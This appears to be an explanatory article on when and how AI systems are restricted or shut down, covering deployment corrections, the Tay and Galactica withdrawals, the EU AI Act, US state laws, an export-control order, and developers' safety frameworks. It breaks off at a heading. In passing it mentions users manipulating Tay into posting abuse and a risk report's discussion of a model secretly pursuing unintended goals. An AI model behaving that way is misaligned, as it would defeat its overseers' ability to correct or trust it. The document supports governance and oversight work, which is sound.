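# When to Switch Off an AI System: Writing Shutdown Conditions, Carrying Them Out, and Why Institutions Resist

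## What switching off an AI system means

A shutdown condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires an organisation to restrict or stop an AI system when a specified event occurs. Nuclear plants, stock exchanges and lifts have long used such rules. A reactor, for example, shuts down when its sensors detect abnormal signals, whether or not its operators have decided to stop it. With AI, the duty falls on both the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work or service, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with an outside supplier's software. In its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks both to have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" any AI system whose results are inconsistent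 with its intended use. Superseding a system means replacing it, disengaging it means taking it out of a process while leaving it intact, and deactivating it means turning it off.

Companies routinely close AI products for commercial reasons. OpenAI shut its video app Sora in March 2026 after struggling with running costs and keeping users, and dropped its Atlas browser that August, as Forristal recounts in *The AI graveyard*. Shutting down a system because it does harm, or might, is harder when it still earns money and people still depend on it.

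### What can be stopped

In a news report, "pause" can mean several things. A developer can halt or postpone a training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a model. It can withhold a finished model from its own staff, cancel a planned release, or close a public service that people already use. It can also cut off only one customer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had taken three of these steps by the end of November 2026. It delayed the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model (one of the most capable models), according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. None of these steps took away a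 model that customers already had. OpenAI took a still narrower step in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had fallen short of safety standards in internal tests, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

Stopping an AI system later in its life affects more people outside the developer. Postponing a training run mostly means delay and expense for the developer. Closing a public service can break the products that other firms have built on it, and O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn in *Deployment corrections* that in certain industries this could cause deaths.

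### The ladder of responses

Most of the available responses fall short of a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe measures a developer can use to restrict a model after release, ranging roughly from mild to drastic. They fit these measures into a four-stage process for responding to incidents. The measures are meant for models that customers reach through the developer's own interface, usually an API (a connection over which one program sends requests to another).

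A developer can first limit who uses the system, either by blocking particular people or groups or by allowing only those on a list. Google took the second approach with Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, when it withheld the model from the public and gave it only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Frequency limits restrict, for example, how many prompts a customer may send in an hour or how many applications may run on the model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly cap, then learns from journalists that people are using its model in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the lower cap for everyone except a few safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. Several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking, it raises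 the cap again.

Limits on capabilities change what the model can do or what output reaches the user. A developer might shorten the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), forbid customers to train the model further, or filter viral genome sequences out of its output. A filter leaves the underlying ability in place. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model on human ratings, a common method, doesn't remove the ability either, but steers the model away from dangerous output.

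A limit on use bars an AI system from certain jobs but still allows others. For example, Anthropic said in its November announcement that it will wait fourteen days before using any new frontier model to help create later ones.

Shutdown, the top rung, has four forms:

- In a market removal, the developer pulls the model from the market, sometimes together with earlier versions, since a rollback (a return to an earlier version) is no help if the older model has the same fault. OpenAI removed a tool for spotting AI-written text in July 2023, as a note on OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) records.
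- Powering off means cutting the electricity to the part of the data centre where the model runs. An operator might do this if it no longer trusted the software controls.
- Decommissioning is permanent retirement, and it raises the question of what becomes of the model, its data, its records and its access rights. O'Brien and colleagues include the destruction of data or equipment, for example by wiping the stored model.
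- A moratorium bars the model's return until an independent reviewer approves it. Drug trials offer a precedent: AstraZeneca needed the approval of regulators in five countries to continue one of its Covid-19 vaccine trials after a pause.

"Ladder" is a loose image, because a developer can combine several measures, for instance by shutting out the general public while letting hospitals keep a version without internet access. A company that can only do nothing or break its customers' products will hesitate, and O'Brien and colleagues hope that the narrower measures on the lower rungs will make it easier to act early, as a precaution.

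### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft launched Tay, an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter in March 2016. The company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, and it already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users. A group of people exploited a weakness to make Tay post abuse, and Microsoft took it down after about 16 hours. Microsoft admitted in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. It said it would bring Tay back only when "confident we can better anticipate malicious intent".

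That is a restart condition, something an organisation must show before a suspended system may run again. It is weak because it doesn't specify how much confidence is enough or who decides. Five days after the apology, Microsoft accidentally re-released Tay during testing, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, and it posted about drugs before a second shutdown.

Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, its language model for science, on 17 November 2022, after three days. The demo had produced text that sounded plausible but was often false and sometimes offensive. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, explained in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company withdrew it to keep people from being misled. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also produced fluent but false text, and kept it running. Pineau maintained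 that Galactica made things up less than other models did. If she is right, the error rate did not determine which system was switched off. She said that people had expected a product, but that Meta had offered a research project without a guide to responsible use.

Microsoft and Meta could withdraw Tay and Galactica within days because hardly anyone had built on them yet. O'Brien and colleagues make this point, and worry that companies will be slower to pull models built into many other products. The two cases are therefore poor evidence of how a shutdown would go at a company whose customers depend on its model.

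### Who can act, and the limit set by open weights

A developer that controls all access to its model can use every form of shutdown. If a partner company holds its own copy, the developer needs a contract requiring the partner to follow the developer's decision. A deployer can stop its own use without affecting other customers, but it needs a fallback, such as an older system, a simpler tool, or people doing the work by hand.

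The cloud host, which rents out the computers a model runs on, generally cannot remove a single feature, but it may be able to shut down the whole model if its contracts and technical access allow. Regulators and courts mostly work by ordering one of these companies to act, and their legal powers differ from place to place.

Switching off an AI system depends on somebody controlling access to it. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, each person who downloads them has a copy that works without any connection to the developer. Deleting the original file or changing the licence for later downloads does not stop existing copies from working.

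When Meta closed its Galactica demo in 2022, it withdrew only the website. The team wrote at the time that the models remained available to researchers, in a statement reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Later that month, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the code. In July 2026, more than three and a half years later, Meta's page *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still offered the largest version and showed 701 downloads in the previous month.

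Restricting who receives the weights does not solve the problem either. When Meta released Llama, its next model, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. VentureBeat reported that someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan a week later.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that their restrictions are largely unenforceable against open models. They see cloud hosts as the main remaining means of control, because serving a large model to many users takes data-centre hardware, and a host can shut down copies on its own machines much as web hosts take down sites that sell illegal drugs. Hosts cannot shut down copies on private hardware. A leak can also force a different company to withdraw a system it still controls, as in one of their scenarios, where attackers use a leaked model to work out ways past the filters on that company's model.

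### Kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition that sets off a restriction or stop. It relies on an indicator, which is the quantity or event that somebody watches, and often on a threshold, which is the value at which the trigger fires. Some of the examples below are real, but those for the legal order and the expiry date are hypothetical.

| Kind of trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance below a floor | Users mark more than 3% of a model's answers as unsatisfactory, and public access closes automatically (a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues). |
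| An incident | A group of users drives a chatbot into posting abuse, as happened with Tay. |
| A capability reached | Somebody designs a harmless organism with a model's help, using the same abilities that a pathogen would require. |
| A safeguard missing or failed | Anthropic will extend its training delay if its progress on safety and security does not satisfy it by January, according to UNN. |
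| A legal order | A data-protection authority orders a firm to stop running residents' records through a model. |
| An expiry date | A city's permission to use a benefits-screening tool lapses after two years unless officials renew it. |

A trigger is set in advance, unlike a reason that a company gives afterwards. When OpenAI launched its text detector in January 2023, it reported that the tool caught 26% of the AI-written text in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing. In July it withdrew the tool for its "low rate of accuracy". The launch announcement had given no minimum accuracy, so a teacher who relied on the detector that spring could not know what result would lead OpenAI to withdraw it.

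Some shutdown triggers are automatic, and others need a person to act. Automatic triggers suit failures that happen faster than people can react, but they detect only what somebody thought to measure. In the 3% scenario, the automatic cut-off leaves the model running for a short list of essential customers, who keep receiving faulty answers. The night staff suspect a hack only after looking into those answers, and they then shut the model down completely.

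Writing a usable condition is much harder than naming its kind, because the people on duty must be able to tell whether it has been met. OpenAI explained that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News quotes in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but an outsider can't tell from this what the bar was. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reprints a passage from November in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This trigger has no indicator or threshold. But a condition must also be broad enough to catch what nobody foresaw, which precision can make harder. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse of Tay, but not for the one that led to its shutdown.

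A shutdown condition also has to bind people who have reasons to ignore it. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Eleven days after its stock market debut, his company announced a 14-day wait. UNN attributes the shorter wait to competition and investors' demands for new releases.

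## What standards and laws require

A law can bind a company that would rather keep its system running, but the AI laws and standards in place by late 2026 offer little help with writing shutdown conditions. Most call for an organisation to be able to stop a system, or to have a policy on stopping it, and let the organisation decide what should trigger a shutdown. The clearest duty to stop a system is in the European Union's AI Act and takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

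### NIST's voluntary framework

Two provisions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework deal with switching systems off. MANAGE 2.4, quoted earlier, covers deactivating systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. GOVERN 1.7 calls for procedures to phase out AI systems safely, without adding to risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. Neither provision contains a number or a deadline.

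NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggestions for carrying out the framework. In the chapter on managing risks, NIST's *Manage*, it lists five occasions on which an organisation may need to bypass or deactivate a system:

- The system reaches the end of its lifetime.
- Its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance.
- The organisation lacks the capacity to reduce the risks adequately.
- The fixes that are feasible fall short of laws, standards or norms.
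- Monitoring reveals an impending risk, and nobody can find or apply a fix in time.

Three of the five occasions depend on whether the organisation can fix the problem, so a drafter can set a deadline for the fix. A hospital could write, for example, that it will stop using a triage tool if the supplier has not corrected a known fault within ten working days. The hospital would have to choose that deadline itself, because NIST doesn't define "timely". NIST doesn't set a tolerance for risk either, so organisations have to rely on their own policies for that occasion.

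NIST also concedes in the Playbook that performance inconsistent with intended use doesn't always increase risk. A recipe chatbot that starts giving correct answers about train times has departed from its intended use, but few people would switch it off for that. MANAGE 2.4, read literally, is too broad to serve as a shutdown trigger. The Playbook recommends reviewing incident thresholds regularly and setting criteria for putting a corrected system back into use.

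NIST came closer to requesting real triggers in its 2024 profile for generative AI, a companion document on systems that produce text, images and the like. Action MG-2.4-004 calls for organisations to establish, and regularly review, specific criteria that warrant deactivating such a system. A related action, *MG-2.4-002* (reproduced on the compliance site myctrl.tools), covers how staff escalate a case that meets the criteria to whoever manages risk for the organisation, either for one context of use or for the whole system. A hospital could stop a chatbot from drafting discharge letters and still let it book appointments. However, under this action, meeting the criteria only sends the case to a manager, who may decide to keep the system running.

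The framework, the Playbook and the generative AI profile are all voluntary, and NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. But under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation can use substantial compliance with the profile as part of a defence. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, so the numbering may change. A company that cites "MANAGE 2.4" in its policy should therefore copy out the wording it relies on.

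### The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, or AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

Duties for the stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Articles 14, 20 and 26, which bear most directly on stopping a system, apply from these dates.

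The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer, whom the Act calls the provider, to enable the people overseeing a system to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping can itself be dangerous. For example, an infusion pump that halts in the middle of a dose may harm the patient. The article doesn't specify when anyone must stop the system.

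Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a developer that has reason to consider that a system on the market breaks the Act's requirements must "immediately" bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". A developer that can repair the fault may therefore leave the system on the market. The duty depends on legal compliance, so incomplete technical documentation is enough to trigger it. Article 20 does not cover a harmful system that satisfies every requirement, but regulators have a separate power to act against such systems.

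The European Commission's *Article 26* places a duty to stop on the deployer. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system, when used according to its instructions, may present a risk, it must inform the supplier and the regulator "without undue delay" and "shall suspend the use of that system". Unlike the developer under Article 20, it cannot choose to repair the system instead. It must also give the people overseeing the system enough training and authority, so a company whose night staff need a vice-president's permission to stop anything would have trouble showing that it had complied.

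How strict this duty is depends on how the Act defines "risk". Article 79 takes the definition from EU product-safety law, where a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. The Act also counts harm to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. It gives no figure for when harm becomes unacceptable, and Article 26 sets no condition for restarting a system, so a deployer has to set both the threshold and the restart condition.

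The same article also shows that legislators can write a precise stopping rule. Police who use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect or a convicted person must, with some exceptions, ask a judge or an independent authority for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. Nobody has to estimate a risk, because the trigger is a refusal by somebody outside the police force. The article is almost as clear that a public authority must not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register, where the Act requires registration.

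A company that breaches the duties in these articles can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for small firms. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

These duties will not apply to many existing systems even after December 2027. The Omnibus keeps an exemption for high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a private employer could keep using an old, unchanged tool indefinitely without coming under Article 26.

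The Omnibus added one ban that takes effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. Developers may not offer a system designed to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant modification, if it lacks reasonable safeguards. For an image generator already on sale, this is a "safeguard missing" trigger, because the developer must add effective safeguards by that date or withdraw the system.

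### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Omnibus did not delay them. The rules have applied to developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. But developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

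Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its wording is oddly looser for this step than for the milder one of requesting safety measures. To request safety measures, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. To request a withdrawal, it needs only to find the step "necessary and appropriate". Although these are called requests, a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

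Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open talks with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to take certain measures, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. A developer could use this route to make its own shutdown condition legally binding, in wording it had proposed.

Developers can also show that they meet their duties by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, or can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. They must then add safeguards and assess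 the model again before proceeding.

The chapter applies earlier than Articles 20 and 26, since it can stop a model during development, before anyone outside the company has used it. Signatories are also expected to set measurable risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, with a safety margin for errors in testing. But each company defines its own tiers and decides whether its model has reached them, so two signatories could test equally dangerous models, reach opposite conclusions, and both claim to have followed the Code.

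### California and New York

California's legislature passed a much more direct rule in 2024. Before training began, SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy under the developer's control, including modified versions. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer's models. Developers would also have had to describe in detail the conditions under which they would order a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

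Early versions of the bill alarmed companies that publish their models' weights, because they cannot shut down every copy. Adding the phrase "controlled by a developer" resolved that concern, but it also excluded the copies that developers cannot shut down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

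SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to shut anything down or to be able to do so. The law took effect in January 2026. The framework must cover the capability thresholds they use (levels of dangerous ability at which they act), how they review safeguards before releasing a model, and how they respond to serious safety incidents. Developers must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

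The law does, however, require a developer to comply with its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company publishes a condition under which it will stop, California can fine it for ignoring that condition. The threat of a fine may also discourage precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break. A company could also delete a stopping condition that had become inconvenient, since the law allows it to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

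The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. The final text drops the ban and instead follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

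### Export control as a way to stop a model

The US government has no general law for withdrawing an AI model, but in June 2026 a licensing order led to two being disabled. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not require a shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

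Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the Commerce Department notify a company that it needs a licence for exports that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching a foreign military-intelligence service. Such a notice, known as an "is informed" letter, can address a single company, so the department doesn't have to write a rule for the whole industry.

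Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions on this, from 2009 to 2014, that were still on the department's website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked it. The military-intelligence rule applies only to certain countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners of every nationality. Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for widely disseminated software, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

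In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), lawmakers also asked whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 law requires before it identifies a technology as emerging. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, leaving unsettled whether he had the power to impose them.

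As a shutdown condition, the order was precise about who could not have access, but Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The restrictions applied "until further notice", so Anthropic could not tell from the letter what would end them. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. A developer cannot write a trigger for a concern that the government has not disclosed, but it can decide in advance who receives a legal order at night and whether its systems can exclude one class of users without excluding everybody.

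### The provisions compared

| Provision and status in late 2026 | Who must act | On what condition | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 (voluntary, under revision) | Any organisation that adopts it | Results inconsistent with intended use | Not stated | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Developer, by building in a way to stop | None; the ability must always exist | Not stated | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
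| EU AI Act, Article 20 (same dates) | Developer | Reason to consider that the system breaks the Act's requirements | Immediately, but a repair may be enough | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | Deployer | Reason to consider that normal use may present a risk | Must report without undue delay; no separate deadline for suspension | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (enforceable since August 2026) | Developer of a general-purpose model | A Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate" | Not stated | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
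| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed | Systemic risk unacceptable by the developer's own criteria | Before proceeding | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Large frontier developer | Whatever its published framework promises | As the framework promises | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | No stopping condition; must publish a framework and report incidents | 72 hours to report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
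| Commerce Department letter (withdrawn June 2026) | Anthropic | Access by any foreign national without a licence | About 90 minutes | Criminal and civil |

### Applying the rules to a biased hiring tool

Suppose a tool for screening job applications reaches the market in early 2028, and a retailer in Lyon buys it. After two months, the personnel department finds that the tool passes 50% of the men and 30% of equally qualified women. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so all three of the main articles apply.

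Only Article 26 would require the retailer to suspend the tool, because a gap of this size between equally qualified applicants gives the retailer good reason to think the tool may violate the right to equal treatment. The retailer would also have to tell the supplier and the regulator, and screen applications some other way. Managers who wanted to keep the tool could still argue that the sample is small, or that the applicants weren't equally qualified. The law doesn't specify how many applications or how large a gap would be enough to require suspension.

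The supplier has an easier choice. If the gap comes from unrepresentative training data, for example, the tool probably breaks the Act's data-quality rules, and Article 20 requires immediate corrective action. Retraining the tool might be enough, so the supplier could in principle keep selling it to other employers while preparing a new version. A regulator that found the tool in breach could order the supplier to repair, withdraw or recall it, and would have to set a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

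If the supplier had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise it instead. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises the developers of such systems, with a few exceptions that don't include hiring. A French regulator with evidence against the supplier would have to ask the AI Office to take up the case, and could wait up to four months for an answer. The AI Office can impose daily penalties on a developer that ignores its orders. The retailer's own duty to suspend would not depend on any of this.

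The other provisions add little. Article 14 would ensure that the retailer's staff could stop or overrule the tool, but would not oblige them to. NIST's framework would lead to a stop only if the retailer had adopted it and chosen a threshold, for example that no group's pass rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's. The tool would fail that threshold, because the women's pass rate is 60% of the men's. California's and New York's frontier laws would not apply even if the retailer were in one of those states, because they deal with catastrophes. SB 53, for instance, concerns risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary discrimination law could make the retailer liable for the unequal treatment in any of these places, but would not necessarily require it to switch off the tool.

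If the tool instead reached the market in 2026, Articles 20 and 26 would not apply to its supplier or the retailer, however large the gap, as long as the design did not change significantly. Fixing the bias could count as a significant change and bring the tool under the Act. A supplier that wanted to avoid the new duties would have a reason to leave the bias in place, and a retailer that wanted a firm right to stop using the tool would need to put one in its contract.

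## The stopping conditions AI developers have set themselves

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both hold a developer to rules it writes for itself, so their force depends on what each company has written. Most large developers now publish a document, usually called a frontier safety framework, on how they will handle their most dangerous models. Nearly all of these developers promise to delay a release in some circumstances. Fewer promise to halt training, and hardly any address withdrawing a model that customers already use.

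### The promise made in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary agreement at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (text in ETO AGORA, 2024) commits each company to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. Each company must also describe what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and may carry on only if it judges the remaining risk low enough.

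The companies' strictest promise is to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. The UK government said in its press release that this applies "in the most extreme circumstances".

Each company judges its own model against its own threshold, as under the EU Code. The promise also doesn't cover a model that turns out to be too dangerous after its release. Its main practical effect was to commit the companies to publishing their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

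### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic would pause training if its models were about to need safeguards it did not have ready. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

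The version 2 editions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also had a section, "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", that set out the steps Anthropic would take if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. It would first try interim measures, which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve. If those were not enough, it would replace the deployed model with a less capable one. If the risk was theft of the model, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the missing security was in place. Few developers have published such a specific rollback plan.

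Even then, the commitment had an exception based on what other developers did. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. By version 2, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

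Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", Anthropic no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. Anthropic itself publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, and periodic Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers examine.

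When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. It credited the old version with pushing its own staff to build safeguards, but argued that tests often failed to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help. Its central argument was that if careful developers stopped and careless ones didn't, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

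Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that if Anthropic no longer had a fixed point at which it had to stop, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, argues instead that the company should unconditionally refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors (AFP interview in The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). But he also believes that only political action will slow the companies down, which is close to Anthropic's argument against pausing alone.

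Painter's objection still holds, even though Anthropic is right that a lone pause could achieve little. A fixed threshold is useful even if a company decides to continue, because the company would at least have to announce that it had reached the threshold and defend going on. The lead condition also requires Anthropic to guess how capable its competitors' unreleased models are, and outsiders can't check the guess.

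### What Anthropic's thresholds do now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, four and a half months after version 3.0, and still included the appendix on competitors. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the ability to automate AI research and the ability to develop novel biological and chemical weapons.

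The report argues from numbered claims that the risk is acceptable. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend, is "very unlikely". Another is that, if a model did have it, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These judgements may be sound, but they don't specify how likely severe hidden misalignment would have to be before Anthropic stopped training. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic maintained that following the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

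Anthropic did meet a threshold in November, one that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

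Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Acting on a forecast is safer in one respect, because a company that waits for proof may notice too late, but outsiders can't repeat a forecast as they might repeat a test. The determination did not commit Anthropic to a halt. The company did delay the early training of its next model later that month, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, discusses its measures under the heading "Voluntary Actions".

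### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI, by contrast, still has a written rule requiring it to halt. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
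| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant, compared with 2024 | Does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

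At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model from theft during development and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. At the Critical level, it also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. It must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

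That instruction is incomplete, because the 2025 document describes security practices and example safeguards for High models but contains no Critical standard. OpenAI would therefore write the restart condition itself, possibly after the stopping condition had been met and with an expensive model on hold. OpenAI seems to have seen the problem, because it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

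On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity.

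OpenAI had paused a good deal of work in the meantime, but some Astra training and evaluation continued under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the instruction to halt depends on when OpenAI specified a Critical standard and whether the new controls met it. The 2025 text contains no such standard, so outsiders cannot use it to judge the controls.

### How OpenAI decides that a model has crossed a threshold

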